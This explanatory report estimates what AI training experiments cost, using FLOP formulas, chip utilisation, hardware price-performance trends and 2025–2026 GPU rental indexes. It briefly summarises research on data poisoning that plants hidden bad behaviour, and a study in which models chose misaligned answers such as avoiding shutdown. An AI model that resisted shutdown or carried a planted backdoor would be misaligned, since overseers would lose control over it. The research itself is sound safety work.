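# The falling cost of AI compute and whether expensive training experiments become routine

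## How the cost of a training experiment is worked out

AI compute is the arithmetic that computer chips do to train and run AI models. Its price matters most for large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, because training one takes an enormous number of calculations. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research organisation updated in November 2026, shows that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought about 49 percent more computing speed each year since 2023. But the compute used to train the largest language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, and the cost of training them is rising about 3.5-fold a year.

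Some questions about AI can be answered only by training a model, which universities and small nonprofits have mostly been unable to afford. One argument is that if compute keeps getting cheaper and training methods keep improving, these experiments will become ordinary research tools within a few years. Judging that argument requires knowing what such an experiment costs and where the money goes.

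### Why some questions require training a model

A training experiment is a study whose result depends on training one or more models under controlled conditions, not only on querying an existing model. *Train Once, Answer All* (Bordt and Pawelczyk, 2025) describes the strictest version, in which researchers train models from scratch and make one targeted change to the data, architecture or learning objective to isolate its effect. Other researchers have used this method to study memorisation, reasoning and data poisoning (planting training text that gives a model a hidden bad behaviour). Most of the expense comes from pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text.

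A model that has read the internet's many stories about machines that deceive or rebel might learn to behave the same way. Prompting a finished chatbot can't settle this, because nobody has an otherwise identical copy that never read those stories. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, therefore trained versions of one model on data that differed only in its material about AI. They then asked each version questions with one well-behaved answer and one misaligned answer, such as avoiding shutdown. The version trained on ordinary data chose the misaligned answer 45 percent of the time. The figure was 31 percent for the version trained without most of the AI-related text, and 9 percent for the version trained with extra documents about well-behaved AI systems.

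Statistical studies of finished models have the same difficulty. Models tend to be more accurate about a fact when its subject and object often appear together in the training text, but that correlation does not establish the cause. *Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) describes a general way to test for the cause by finding the training documents that seem relevant to a fact, editing them, training a model on the edited text, and comparing it with one trained on the original text.

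Fine-tuning, a shorter round of further training on a finished model, is far cheaper than pretraining and often good enough, but it is a poor guide to what a model would be like if it had never learned something. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes earlier work by Jain and colleagues, which found that fine-tuning typically puts a thin "wrapper" over a model's capabilities and that a little more training brings the hidden ones back. O'Brien and colleagues instead left text related to biological threats out of pretraining. Their models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning meant to restore the knowledge, over ten times as many as models with safeguards added after pretraining. *The Finetuner's Fallacy* (2026) cites two more studies in which behaviours learned in pretraining were hard to remove later.

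Some experiments need a model that was not trained on certain information. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026), for example, presents a 13-billion-parameter model trained only on text from before 1931 and measures how surprising later events are to it.

Still, an experiment does not always require training a model from zero. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit of their well-behaved examples by adding them only in the last 10 percent of training. Nadkarni and colleagues restart from a checkpoint, a saved copy of a partly trained model, and repeat only the stretch they have edited. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), a guide from a company that trains and shares open models, advises readers to spend a few days prompting and fine-tuning an existing model before training their own.

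### From model size to dollars

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, which training tunes. Tokens are the pieces of text that the model reads, usually a word or part of one. A FLOP, short for floating-point operation, is a single addition or multiplication, and the compute of a training run is its total number of FLOP. The usual estimate goes back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020):

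compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of FLOP that training needs per parameter for each token. In the forward pass, the model predicts a token by multiplying by each parameter once and adding the result to a running sum, which takes 2 FLOP per parameter. Training then works backwards through the model to find how each parameter should change. According to Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, this backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic, or 4 FLOP per parameter, because each layer needs one calculation for its own parameters and another for the error passed to the previous layer.

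The rule leaves out some arithmetic, chiefly a part of the attention mechanism (the component that relates each token to earlier ones) that takes more computation as the model reads longer text at once. *Compute-Constrained Data Selection* (2024) reports a full count that is 12 percent higher than the rule's estimate for Meta's Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters and 20 percent higher for the one with 70 billion. For most budgets, this error is small compared with the others.

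The calculation changes in two common cases. A mixture-of-experts model sends each token through only some of its parameters, so only these active parameters count. Reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model improves by trial and error, also uses compute to generate and score attempts. For every generated token, *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) counts 2 FLOP per parameter for the forward pass that generates the attempt, 2 for a second model's forward pass to score it, and the usual 6 for training on it, a total of 10.

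Researchers mostly pay for chips by the GPU-hour, which is one AI chip used for one hour. Each chip has a theoretical peak speed in FLOP per second. Utilisation is the share of that peak that a real training run achieves. The rest of the calculation is then:

GPU-hours = compute ÷ (peak speed × utilisation × 3,600)

cost = GPU-hours × hourly price

Suppose a group wants to train a model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens. Twenty tokens per parameter is a common yardstick, called the Chinchilla ratio after the model in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). That paper also found that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion as budgets rise, so a model twice the size needs four times the compute. At 6 FLOP per parameter per token, the run needs 6 × 10⁹ × 20 × 10⁹ = 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. An Nvidia H100, a widely used data-centre chip, has a peak of 989 trillion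 FLOP per second at the 16-bit precision usual in training. At 40 percent utilisation it delivers about 396 trillion, so the run takes about 303,000 seconds, or 84 GPU-hours. Rental prices vary a good deal, but at a round $3 per GPU-hour the run costs about $250. Eight chips would finish it overnight.

This estimate can be checked against real training runs. Hugging Face trained test models of about 1.2 billion parameters at 42,000 tokens per second on each H100. At that speed, 20 billion tokens take 132 GPU-hours and cost about $400. The models are slightly bigger than the one in the example, and their utilisation works out at only slightly over 30 percent. Hugging Face's *Training a 2.7B MoE from scratch for $200* describes another run in this price range, in which volunteers took turns training a small mixture-of-experts model on about 5.2 billion tokens, using about 90 H100-hours.

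The formula is more accurate for a larger run, though partly by luck. O'Brien and colleagues trained a model with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. At 40 percent utilisation the formula gives about 16,000 GPU-hours, and they report 15,632. But they also report a utilisation of 56 percent, which would lower the formula's answer to 11,300. The discrepancy is probably due to activation checkpointing, a memory-saving technique they used that repeats much of the forward pass. If their operation count includes the repeated work, their chips were doing roughly 8 FLOP per parameter per token instead of 6, which would bring the formula's answer close to the reported GPU-hours. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) leaves such repeated work out of its count, so anyone who borrows a utilisation figure has to check whether it includes that work.

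Utilisation is also the number researchers are most likely to get badly wrong. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from other chips. *Benchmarking Distilled Language Models* (2026) cites 38 to 43 percent for Meta's Llama 3.1 on H100s, so 40 percent is a fair assumption for a well-run project. Epoch AI suggests 30 percent for language models. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives 21 percent on Nvidia's newer B300 chips, or 18 percent including the slow periods after restarts. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) timed training on typical university hardware with default settings and found that estimates assuming full utilisation were too optimistic by a factor of six. At 21 percent utilisation, the $250 run would cost about $480.

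### From one run to a whole experiment

An experiment usually needs more than one training run. The simplest comparison takes two models, one with the change under study and a control without it. Tice and colleagues needed four versions for their main comparison. Training each one in full would take about 20,000 H100-hours, or $60,000 at $3 an hour, but they avoided most of the control's cost by starting it from a model that O'Brien and colleagues had already released.

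Random variation between runs raises the cost of an experiment, because each version of the model has to be trained several times. A model starts out as random numbers and reads its data in random order, so two runs with different random seeds (the values that set both) end up slightly different. In *DataDecide*, Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained 1-billion-parameter models three times each and found that the standard deviation of accuracy between seeds could be as high as 2 percentage points on most tests. With that much variation, the smallest difference that three runs of each version can show is a little over 3 points, by the usual standard of two standard errors. Showing a 1-point difference between two versions would take about 32 runs of each, or 64 runs in total, which would cost $16,000 at $250 per run.

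The cost of an experiment also includes the work done before the main runs start. Hyperparameters are settings that researchers choose in advance, such as the learning rate, which controls how far the parameters move at each step. A poor choice can make a good idea look bad, so careful groups try many values in a sweep. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), the sweep cost about as much as the experiment it supported. Pilot runs and mistakes add to the cost too. Hugging Face spent 276,480 GPU-hours on the main run of SmolLM3, a model with 3 billion parameters. More than 100 trial runs, a forced restart and debugging took another 161,280 GPU-hours, equal to 58 percent of the main run.

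In the 1-billion-parameter example, training two versions with three seeds each takes six runs, which cost about $1,500. If preparation adds 58 to 100 percent, the total is $2,400 to $3,000, or ten to twelve times the price of one run. The ratio is similar for O'Brien and colleagues' project, where one run would cost about $47,000 at $3 an hour and the compute contract for all the pretraining came to $476,000.

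Researchers have found ways to lower the multiplier. Magnusson and colleagues stopped most of their repeat runs of models below full size a quarter of the way through. Bordt and Pawelczyk fitted ten experiments into one training run, changing only 1.8 percent of the training data in total. This method works only if the experiments don't affect one another, and it can't answer a question that requires changing most of the data, as talkie did.

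### Three costs that are easy to confuse

When someone says that an experiment has become ten times cheaper, the claim can refer to any of three costs.

The cost of repeating a procedure is the cost of running the same training procedure, step for step, today. For example, the makers of Pythia-1B, a small open model, trained it on 64 GPUs for three days, or 192 GPU-days. Khandelwal and colleagues estimated from timed training steps that, with better software and the same hyperparameters, four GPUs could do it in 18 days, or 72 GPU-days.

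The cost of matching a result is the cost of reaching the same measured performance today by any method, including a different architecture or better data. Current cheap retrainings of GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, match its results in this sense.

The cost of keeping pace is the price of running an experiment at a fixed fraction of frontier compute, the compute used to train the largest and most capable models of the day. A researcher who trains at a thousandth of the frontier this year will need a much bigger run to train at a thousandth in three years.

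These costs can move in opposite directions. A three-year projection for the $250 run, using Epoch AI's growth rates, assumes that rental prices fall as fast as chips improve per dollar, by a factor of 1.49 a year. It also assumes that better methods halve the compute needed for the same result every year, which is a round number for illustration.

| Cost | Compute in three years (FLOP) | Price today | Price in three years |
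|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating the procedure | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | $250 | about $76 |
| Matching the result | 1.5 × 10¹⁹ | $250 | about $9 |
| Keeping pace with the frontier | 1.5 × 10²² | $250 | about $9,500 |

Frontier compute grows 125-fold over the three years, while cheaper chips cut the cost per unit of compute by only a factor of 3.3. At 20 tokens per parameter, a run whose compute grows as fast as frontier compute trains a model with 11 billion parameters instead of 1 billion.

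The relevant cost depends on the research question. Someone checking a published finding about a particular training recipe has to repeat that recipe, even if a better one exists. Someone studying how a model does grade-school arithmetic can use the cheapest method that produces a model able to do it. If the behaviour being studied appears only in models near the frontier, the relevant cost is that of training such a model.

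### What "routine" means

In this report, an experiment is routine when an ordinary research group can afford to repeat it several times within one project. The table gives rough budget levels based on this definition, which are a working convention, not a standard in the field. The model sizes assume H100s at $3 an hour, 40 percent utilisation and 20 tokens per parameter.

| Price of one run | H100-hours | Model size (parameters) | Who can repeat it |
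|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 330 | 2 billion | Most groups with some compute of their own |
| $10,000 | 3,300 | 6 billion | Well-funded groups |
| $100,000 | 33,000 | 20 billion | Few groups; for most, one run is the whole project |
| $1 million | 330,000 | 63 billion | Companies and large consortia |

Only the first two levels count as routine, and the second barely does, because a whole experiment can cost ten times as much as one run. Even $1,000 is hard for some groups to afford. Khandelwal and colleagues surveyed 50 academic researchers in April 2024 and found that a typical one could use four GPUs for days at a time, and that 85 percent had no money for cloud computing. $1,000 rents four H100s for three and a half days. Only a tenth of the respondents had H100s, and the same work would take about eleven days on four of the older A100s. The survey is small and more than two years old,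 so it gives only a rough idea of what an ordinary group has now.

Several of the projects above fall between $10,000 and $100,000 a run, including O'Brien and colleagues' models, Tice and colleagues' models, and talkie. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) reports that talkie trained on 260 billion tokens, for which the formula gives about 14,000 GPU-hours, or $43,000. The main run of SmolLM3 would cost about $830,000. The 1-billion-parameter example is already routine by this definition, so the interesting cases are a step or two above it in cost.

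### The argument in four premises

The case that today's expensive training experiments will become routine rests on four premises:

1. Compute gets cheaper.
2. The same result needs less of it.
3. An experiment of today's size stays informative.
4. Compute is what keeps the experiment rare.

Cheaper compute slowly lowers the cost of repeating a procedure. If rental prices fell by a factor of 1.49 a year, the cost of a $100,000 run would take almost six years to fall to $10,000. Better methods would shorten the wait, but only for researchers free to change the procedure. Most published efficiency gains also concern performance on standard measures, which may not be what an experiment is studying.

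Falling prices can make expensive training experiments routine only if small models remain informative about large ones. If they don't, researchers would have to keep pace with the largest models, and the cost of doing so more than triples every year at current rates. Whether small models are informative will depend on the question. Findings about how models memorise text, for example, may carry over to large models much better than findings about long-range planning.

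Most of the academics in the survey by Khandelwal and colleagues wanted to run more expensive experiments and said they would if they had the hardware. This is some evidence that compute is the real obstacle, but it relies on people's predictions about themselves. Someone still has to write the training code, prepare the data and notice when a run has gone wrong, and the formula doesn't include that work.

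## How much compute a dollar of AI chips buys

Whether compute gets cheaper depends first on the price-performance of chips, which is their computing speed divided by their purchase price. Published estimates of how fast it improves range from about 30 to 49 percent a year, so a tenfold gain takes roughly six to nine years. The estimates differ mostly because researchers made different choices about what to count.

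### How researchers measure price-performance

Nearly all the estimates take peak speed from the manufacturer's specification sheet, so a better figure helps a researcher only if utilisation holds up.

Peak speed also depends on the number format, which sets how many bits the chip uses for each number. Older software mostly used 32 bits, training today usually uses 16, and recent chips can also work with 8 or 4. Halving the bits usually doubles the speed. At 8 bits, for example, the H100's peak is 1,980 trillion operations per second, twice its 16-bit peak, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023).

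To compare chips across formats, Epoch AI now uses total processing performance, a measure also used in US export rules. It is the chip's peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in the format. An H100 scores the same at 16 bits and at 8, because halving the bits doubles its speed. A chip's score comes from its best format, so a shorter format raises the score only if halving the bits more than doubles the speed.

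Prices are harder to find than speeds because Nvidia rarely publishes them for its top chips. Researchers piece them together from news reports, executives' remarks and analysts' estimates. Epoch AI uses $30,000 for an H100 in 2023, $28,000 in 2024 and $26,000 in 2025. These prices cover the chip and the module it sits on, but not the server it needs to run. Epoch AI cites one estimate that a complete server with eight H100s costs 38 percent more than the chips alone. For the newer GB200, which Nvidia sells mainly in racks of 72, the rack costs $44,000 to $49,000 per chip, while a similar standalone chip costs $30,000 to $40,000. Because the extra cost is similar in both generations, leaving it out makes compute look cheaper than it is but barely changes the growth rate of compute per dollar. These figures also exclude electricity and cooling.

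The last choice is how to adjust for inflation. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* uses consumer prices, after some debate among its staff, because they show what else the money could have bought. Epoch AI also uses consumer prices, and puts growth in performance per dollar at 49 percent a year after inflation adjustment and 45 percent before it. The lower figure is the right one for a group whose grant is fixed in dollars.

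### The 2026 estimate

Epoch AI published its current estimate in August 2026. It covers 24 chips and every quarter from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025. For each quarter, it divides the total performance of the chips sold by the total spent on them:

performance per dollar = Σ (performance × units sold) ÷ Σ (price × units sold)

The average gives the most weight to the best-selling chips. It rose from 5.6 × 10¹¹ to 1.4 × 10¹² bit-operations per second per dollar. A fitted trend gives growth of 49 percent a year, or a doubling every 1.7 years, with a 90 percent interval of 36 to 66 percent for the annual growth rate.

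Price-performance rose only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, while most of the money went on H100s. It then roughly doubled each year as spending shifted to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which includes the GB200 and GB300. The average dollar spent in 2025 bought 91 percent more performance than in 2024. The three years of data contain only one changeover of this kind, so the true uncertainty is probably wider than the interval. The same trend fitted in mid-2024 would have shown almost no progress.

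A longer comparison is somewhat reassuring. In constant dollars, the GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as Nvidia's P100 did at its 2016 launch, but it has about 200 times the performance. That is 37 times as much performance per dollar, a gain of 47 percent a year over a little more than nine years.

The measure doesn't account for how fast a chip can fetch data from memory or how well chips work together, both of which matter to a buyer. It uses a single price over time for every chip except the H100, so later discounts on the others don't appear. The data also omit some specialised chips, such as those from Cerebras and Groq.

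### What an experiment in 16-bit arithmetic gains

Some of the recent growth in performance per dollar doesn't help training runs that have to stay at 16 bits. By Epoch AI's figures, the GB300 delivers about a third more performance per dollar than the GB200. But Epoch AI's hardware data list the same 16-bit speed for both, 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, and the GB300 costs about 16 percent more. Its advantage comes from 4-bit arithmetic. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* that the B300, the standalone version of the chip, runs 4-bit operations 3.1 times as fast as 8-bit ones, instead of the usual two times.

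The next table shows peak operations per second per dollar for each format, calculated from Epoch AI's scores. Values are scaled so that an H100 running at 16 bits, at its 2025 price, equals 1.

| Chip | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1 | 2 | not supported |
| GB200 | 1.8 | 3.5 | 7.0 |
| GB300 | 1.5 | 3.1 | 9.3 |

A 16-bit run gets slightly less compute per dollar from the GB300 than from the older GB200. Moving from 16 bits on an H100 to 8 bits on a GB200 gives 3.5 times as much compute per dollar, but switching to 8 bits on the H100 would already double it.

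If the GB300 is counted at its 16-bit speed in Epoch AI's quarterly figures, fitting the same kind of trend gives a growth rate of about 40 percent a year instead of 49. At that rate, a tenfold gain takes almost seven years instead of six. The 40 percent rate is the better starting point for planning a 16-bit experiment.

Even that assumes equal utilisation on old and new chips. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives 21 percent utilisation for B300s, about half of what well-run projects get from H100s. At those rates, a GB300 would do less 16-bit training per dollar than an H100. One project is weak evidence about a new chip, and software usually improves, but early buyers may not get the gain that the specifications imply.

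### Why the estimates differ

Until recently, most estimates put the doubling time between two and three years.

| Estimate | Chips | What it measures | Growth per year | Years to a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2022 | 470 GPUs, 2006–2021 | 32-bit speed | 33% | 8.2 |
| Epoch AI, 2023 | GPUs used for machine learning | 32-bit speed | 39% | 7 |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Leading data-centre chips | Speed per dollar of server cost | 30% | 8.8 |
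| Del Sozzo and colleagues, 2026 | Nvidia data-centre GPUs, 2007–2025 | 16-bit speed | 41% | 6.7 |
| Epoch AI, 2026 | 24 chips, weighted by spending | Total processing performance | 49% | 5.8 |

The 2022 analysis called a doubling time below two years implausible. It gave every GPU model equal weight, including gaming cards that hardly anyone used for AI. The 2024 figure comes from *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30 % Each Year* (Rahman, 2024). For that estimate, Epoch AI divided the price of an eight-chip server by eight and adjusted for inflation with a producer price index instead of a consumer price index.

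Del Sozzo and colleagues collected data on 102 Nvidia GPUs and give two reasons why they find faster progress than Epoch AI's older work. They study only the product line that most AI developers buy. They also treat a chip's ordinary arithmetic units and its tensor cores, which are special units for multiplying blocks of numbers, as one resource. Epoch AI had fitted separate trends to the two, so neither trend included the jump in speed when developers moved from ordinary units to tensor cores. One weakness of the newer study is that about a third of the GPUs had no usable price and were left out of the per-dollar analysis.

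The 41 percent figure is very close to the 40 percent from Epoch AI's recent data at 16 bits. The agreement may be partly luck, since one study uses launch prices over 18 years and the other uses spending over three years.

Huang's law, named after Nvidia's chief executive, gives a much higher figure, a thousandfold gain in AI computing speed per chip from 2016 to 2024. That figure compares 16-bit speed on the first chip with 4-bit speed on the last, and it includes a doubling that is available only when half the numbers in a calculation are zero. Those two changes account for a factor of eight, and the figure doesn't adjust for the price of the chips.

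### Where the gains come from

The oldest source of improvement is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. More transistors make room for more arithmetic units, which benefits every experiment. But this progress is fairly slow. Epoch AI puts the growth in raw operations per second at around 20 percent a year and attributes the remaining gains to tensor cores and shorter number formats.

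In 2017 Nvidia introduced tensor cores, which speed up the multiplication of large blocks of numbers. Training a language model consists mostly of this multiplication, so nearly all such experiments can use them. Epoch AI found that a typical chip runs 16-bit tensor operations about 8 times as fast as its ordinary 32-bit operations, and 8-bit ones about 13 times as fast. It estimated that gains of this size equal three to nine years of normal progress. But these gains can be made only once, and anyone who trains at 16 bits on tensor cores already has most of them.

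Whether an experiment can use numbers shorter than 16 bits depends on its purpose. Shorter numbers mean coarser rounding, which can make a model less accurate. A group repeating a published procedure has to keep the original format, or the format will be a second change to the experiment. Switching to 8 bits is an option when the group only needs to match a result and the finished model performs as well.

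Larger chips also add speed, but they do less to improve speed per dollar. Nvidia's chips had reached roughly the largest size that manufacturing equipment can print in one piece, so each Blackwell GPU joins two pieces of silicon in a single package. The buyer gets a faster GPU but also pays for more silicon. This partly explains why Del Sozzo and colleagues find that 16-bit speed per GPU rises 62 percent a year but speed per dollar rises only 41 percent.

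Memory has improved much more slowly. In the same study, the speed per dollar at which a GPU can read its main memory rose only 8 percent a year, and memory capacity per dollar rose 9 percent. A run that spends most of its time waiting for data will get cheaper at closer to those rates. Generating text one token at a time is the usual example, and reinforcement learning does a lot of it. Better software and system design can make up some of the difference. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. That result is for running finished models, and training may not have improved as much.

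### Why Google's and Amazon's chips look so cheap

Epoch AI rates chips by compute per dollar, with an H100 at its 2025 price set to 1. A GB300 scores 2.3, Amazon's Trainium2 scores 4.4, and Google's TPU v6e scores 5.9. A researcher might conclude that switching from Nvidia's chips to Google's would cut costs by more than half.

Most of the difference comes from profit margins. Epoch AI uses the price outside customers pay for Nvidia's chips, but for the chips Google and Amazon design largely for their own data centres, it uses what each company pays its manufacturing partners. It estimates that an Nvidia B200 costs about $6,400 to make, a fifth or less of the $30,000 to $40,000 that Nvidia's chief executive said it would sell for. Epoch AI assumes that Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, keeps a gross margin of 50 to 65 percent. If Nvidia took the same margin, a B200 would sell for $13,000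 to $18,000 and score between 3.2 and 4.5, not far behind the TPU.

Outsiders mostly rent these chips through Google's and Amazon's cloud services, which add their own margin. Google and Broadcom recently started selling TPUs directly to other companies, but the data do not yet include those sales. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) reports Google's claim that its newer Ironwood TPU costs 44 percent less to own and run than a GB200 server. That figure is also based on Google's own purchasing costs.

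### Whether the trend can last

Chip manufacturing is getting more expensive. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, plans to charge 5 to 10 percent more for its most advanced processes in 2027, according to a report covered by Shilov (2026), in *TSMC eyes price hikes of up to 25% on chip production services*. Customers who want more AI chips than they first ordered would pay another 10 to 15 percent. TechSpot's *Wafer prices may climb up to 20% next year* (2026) reports that Taiwanese chip designers have started receiving notices of price increases. A wafer is the silicon disc that manufacturers cut into chips. An existing process puts the same number of transistors on each wafer, so a 10 percent rise in the wafer price makes each transistor 10 percent more expensive. The cost per transistor falls only when a new process increases transistor density by a larger percentage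 than it increases the wafer price.

Higher wafer prices directly add little to the cost of an AI chip, though. Epoch AI estimates that processor silicon accounted for only 13 percent of component costs in late 2025. If that share applies to the B200, a 25 percent increase in wafer prices would add about $200 to the cost of a chip that sells for more than $30,000.

Memory is a bigger threat. Its share of component costs rose from 52 percent in early 2024 to 63 percent in late 2025, and Del Sozzo and colleagues warn that a shortage is pushing memory prices up. On the same assumptions, if memory prices doubled, a B200 would cost about $4,000 more to make. If Nvidia raised its price enough to keep a 75 percent margin, the buyer would pay about $16,000 more, which would undo about a year of progress.

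Nvidia has announced more generations of chips and promises they will be much faster. But Del Sozzo and colleagues doubt that progress will continue at its past rate, because much of it came from using numbers with fewer bits and from joining pieces of silicon together. Numbers can't shrink much below 4 bits, and each added piece of silicon costs money.

Nvidia's margin leaves some room for prices to fall even if technical progress slows. Cutting it to Broadcom's level would make a B200 at least 40 percent cheaper, a one-time drop equal to more than a year of progress at the recent rate. AMD is the most obvious source of price pressure, since its best GPU of 2025 was 12 percent faster than Nvidia's at 16 bits. But Del Sozzo and colleagues think that lead is too small to draw many buyers away from Nvidia's better software.

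## What researchers pay to rent chips

Most researchers benefit from better-value chips only through lower rents, but rents rose in 2026. Silicon Data, a company that tracks rental prices, put the H100 at $3.08 per GPU-hour on 29 November 2026, 57 percent more than a year earlier. Its index for the newer B200 rose by the same percentage, from $4.59 to $7.21. A training run that cost $100,000 in November 2025 therefore cost about $157,000 a year later. If rents had followed the trend in chip price-performance, it would have cost about $67,000.

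### Why most groups rent

At Epoch AI's 2025 prices, eight H100s cost $208,000, or about $287,000 with the server. Renting eight H100s at $3.08 per chip per hour would cost $287,000 after about 16 months of non-stop use. An owner also pays for electricity, cooling and staff, so buying makes sense only for a group that can keep its chips busy for well over a year. Most training experiments take days or weeks. A group whose university cluster is too small for an experiment usually has to rent, unless it can get a grant or donated compute.

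### What sets the price of a GPU-hour

In the long run, rents have to cover the cost of buying and running the chips. Over a year or two they can be far above or below that cost, because the number of chips in data centres changes slowly. An H100's owner gains by renting it out at any price above its running costs, so a glut can push rents very low. In a shortage, owners can charge what the highest bidders will pay.

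The price also depends on who owns the chip. Hyperscalers are the giant cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Neoclouds are newer companies, such as CoreWeave and Lambda, that specialise in renting out AI chips. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* found in May 2026 that hyperscalers listed the same GPU at three to six times the cheapest neocloud price.

Contract length matters about as much. According to *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026), a report by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, most rentals are under contracts of six months or more, at privately negotiated prices. AI labs sign four- or five-year contracts for tens of thousands of chips at a time. Much of what people can rent by the hour is leftover capacity.

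*Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared contracts by yearly revenue per megawatt of data-centre capacity. Deals of three to six months brought in about $40 million, while five-year deals brought in $9.7 million to $18.7 million. SemiAnalysis' figures imply about 480 GB300 chips per megawatt, which puts the short deals at roughly $9.50 per GPU-hour and the long ones at $2.30 to $4.50. Some of the gap may come from when the companies signed, because rents were lower in 2025.

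A small group can't get the long-contract discount. In March 2026 a one-year H100 contract cost about $2.35 per GPU-hour, so renting a standard eight-chip server for the year cost about $165,000 and provided 70,080 GPU-hours. The 1-billion-parameter example run takes 84 GPU-hours. Minimum orders also grow when chips are scarce. SemiAnalysis reported that some large neoclouds had stopped renting out single servers, and that half the providers it asked for 64 H100s or H200s had none left.

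### The H100's fall and rise

SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* includes a price history for the H100. The composite index averages prices across the whole market, and the contract column gives the middle half of the prices in the firm's survey.

| Period | Composite index | One-year contract |
|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2023 | $6.62 | $2.65–3.30 |
| Last quarter of 2024 | $3.91 | $1.90–2.10 |
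| Second quarter of 2025 | $3.34 | $1.80–2.10 |
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $1.45–1.95 |
| March 2026 | $2.80 | $2.00–2.70 |

For two years, rents fell roughly in line with the purchase trend. The composite index dropped by a factor of about 1.5 a year and contract prices by about 1.3. The typical one-year H100 contract then rose from $1.70 in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, back to its level of spring 2024. Most people in the industry had expected H100 rents to fall considerably further once large numbers of Blackwell chips arrived.

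The composite index hardly moved during those five months. Companies that rent chips by the hour usually post a fixed price and seldom change it, so in a shortage they sell out before they raise prices. SemiAnalysis listed hourly H100s as sold out from February to April 2026, while posted prices remained stable.

Rental prices kept rising through the summer. Digital Citizen reports that an H100 rented for just under $2 at the start of the year and was approaching $3 by August, which fits Silicon Data's figures.

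### Why the indexes disagree

Around the end of November 2026, four indexes of the B200's rental price ranged from $6.62 to $8.92 an hour. They differ partly because some use completed rentals and others use advertised prices. In mid-October, for example, an index of completed neocloud rentals put the H100 at $2.74 an hour, while the median of 36 advertised prices was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026).

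The mix of providers also matters a lot because hyperscalers charge much more than neoclouds. Suppose neoclouds rent out a B200 for $5 and a hyperscaler charges $14, which SemiAnalysis saw customers paying for some of Amazon's B200s in early 2026. An index that gives the hyperscaler a fifth of the weight would come to $6.80, and one that gives it two-fifths would come to $8.60, so weighting alone could produce most of the range. SemiAnalysis gives hyperscalers more weight than neoclouds but doesn't publish the exact weights.

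Index makers also differ in how they handle sudden price changes. SemiAnalysis rejects any price that jumps implausibly far in one step, and reuses a provider's last accepted price for a while when a new one is missing. This protects the index from bad data but can delay when a real price change shows up in it.

Sources differ even more on how much prices rose. The investor Tunguz reports that the B200 index from Ornn, another price tracker, was $2.31 in early March 2026. By late November it was around $9, nearly four times as high, whereas Silicon Data's index rose 57 percent in a year. Rents clearly went up, but a group budgeting for an experiment should get actual quotes.

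S&P Global, a large financial data company, started publishing daily rental prices for the H100, H200, B200 and B300 on 1 December 2026. 吳 (2026), in *標普全球推出首批 GPU 算力價格指標 將 AI 算力變大宗商品*, reports that S&P prices on-demand rentals separately from interruptible ones, which the provider can cut off. These prices may eventually become a common standard, but only if cloud companies and traders adopt them.

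### Whether newer chips are cheaper to rent

A newer chip can cost more per hour and still make an experiment cheaper by finishing it sooner. Nvidia lists the B200's peak 16-bit speed as 2,250 trillion FLOP per second in its specification sheets, about 2.3 times the H100's. The H200 has the same peak speed as the H100 but more memory. The next table applies these speeds to the 1-billion-parameter example run, again at 40 percent utilisation.

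| Index and date | Chip | Price per GPU-hour | Cost of the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon Data, November 2025 | H100 | $1.96 | $165 |
| Silicon Data, November 2025 | B200 | $4.59 | $170 |
| Silicon Data, November 2026 | H100 | $3.08 | $260 |
| Silicon Data, November 2026 | B200 | $7.21 | $267 |
| Ornn, November 2026 | H200 | $6.53 | $550 |
| Ornn, November 2026 | B200 | $9.07 | $336 |

According to Silicon Data's figures, renting a B200 cost about 3 percent more than renting an H100 for the same amount of 16-bit arithmetic, in both 2025 and 2026. The difference was the same for 8-bit arithmetic. Buyers, by contrast, got about 1.8 times as much 16-bit compute per dollar from the GB200, a close relative of the B200, as from an H100. Renters got none of that gain, so the chips' owners kept it.

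However, a 3 percent difference is much smaller than the differences between indexes. On SemiAnalysis' composite index in April 2026, the H100 cost $2.82 and the B200 $3.68, which made the run 43 percent cheaper on the B200. The B200 is also the better value on Ornn's figures, but there the comparison is with the H200, whose price probably reflects demand for its extra memory from companies that run large finished models. A researcher training a small model doesn't need that memory and has no reason to pay for it.

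Low utilisation could easily reverse any of these results. At the *Beam Model Technical Report*'s 21 percent, the $267 run would cost about $510.

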